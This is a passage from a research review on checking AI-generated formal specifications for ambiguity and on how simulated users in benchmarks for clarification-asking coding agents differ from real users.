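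However, both searches depend on the formal rules. In one task, the two translations and all three programs read an ambiguous phrase the same way, and the method wrongly certified all three programs. Adding a translation that read the phrase differently removed the error, but somebody has to suspect that another reading exists before asking for one. The searches also cover only the inputs and outputs that the formal description names. If the description of a database never mentions crashes, the solver cannot show that the rules allow data to disappear after a crash.

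Having a model write in a different language may bring out a reading that it otherwise rarely uses. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a task that left open how to treat an empty word, which allowed two plausible readings. When a model wrote its specifications directly, only a few candidates used the first reading. With one intermediate language, eight out of ten used the first, and with another, all ten used the second. Anyone who saw only those last ten would have concluded that the task was clear. This is a single case that the researchers found while examining their results by hand.

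Repeated translation finds some real ambiguities. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a model formalized each of 64 requirements for a haemodialysis machine five times, and its versions of 12 requirements differed. Two requirements set different limits for detecting air in the blood, one for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the other for "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which limit applied at exactly 200 mL/min. After an automated process clarified the wording, all the translations agreed. This shows that the model now interprets the text consistently, but a clinician would still have to determine which limit is safe at 200 mL/min.

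### How simulated users differ from real ones

Most of these results depend on a simulated user who knows the answer. When Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder on a larger scale, a correct reference program answered the questions. Within five questions, the share of problems for which the first suggested program was right rose by about 46 percentage points. The reference program made no mistakes, but half of the people asked for the output for [1, 2, 4, 6] got it wrong.

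The other simulated users also give agents more help than real users might, but in different ways. In Ambig-SWE, agents that had to ask questions solved up to 74 per cent more problems than agents that couldn't. The simulated user there also knew which files needed changing, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may be less cooperative. In SWE-Clar, the simulated client had complete written requirements that stayed fixed throughout the conversation, and a supervising model checked each reply for accuracy and completeness before the agent saw it.

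When a gap is made by removing a sentence from a complete text, somebody has already put the missing information into words, which may make it the easiest kind of gap to fill. Real customers may be unable to answer even a perfect question, like the hospital pharmacist who can't explain what makes a dose look odd. Asking therefore probably helps less with real users, at least when the missing knowledge is tacit.

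In some ways, though, simulated users are harder to deal with than real ones. In Trinh and colleagues' test, any question that didn't target a planted gap got the reply "irrelevant question". In ClarifyCodeBench, the simulated user answered such questions by saying that the point wasn't ambiguous, even if the agent had found a real ambiguity that the researchers had overlooked. A human customer might have understood what the agent meant, or mentioned something important that it hadn't asked about.
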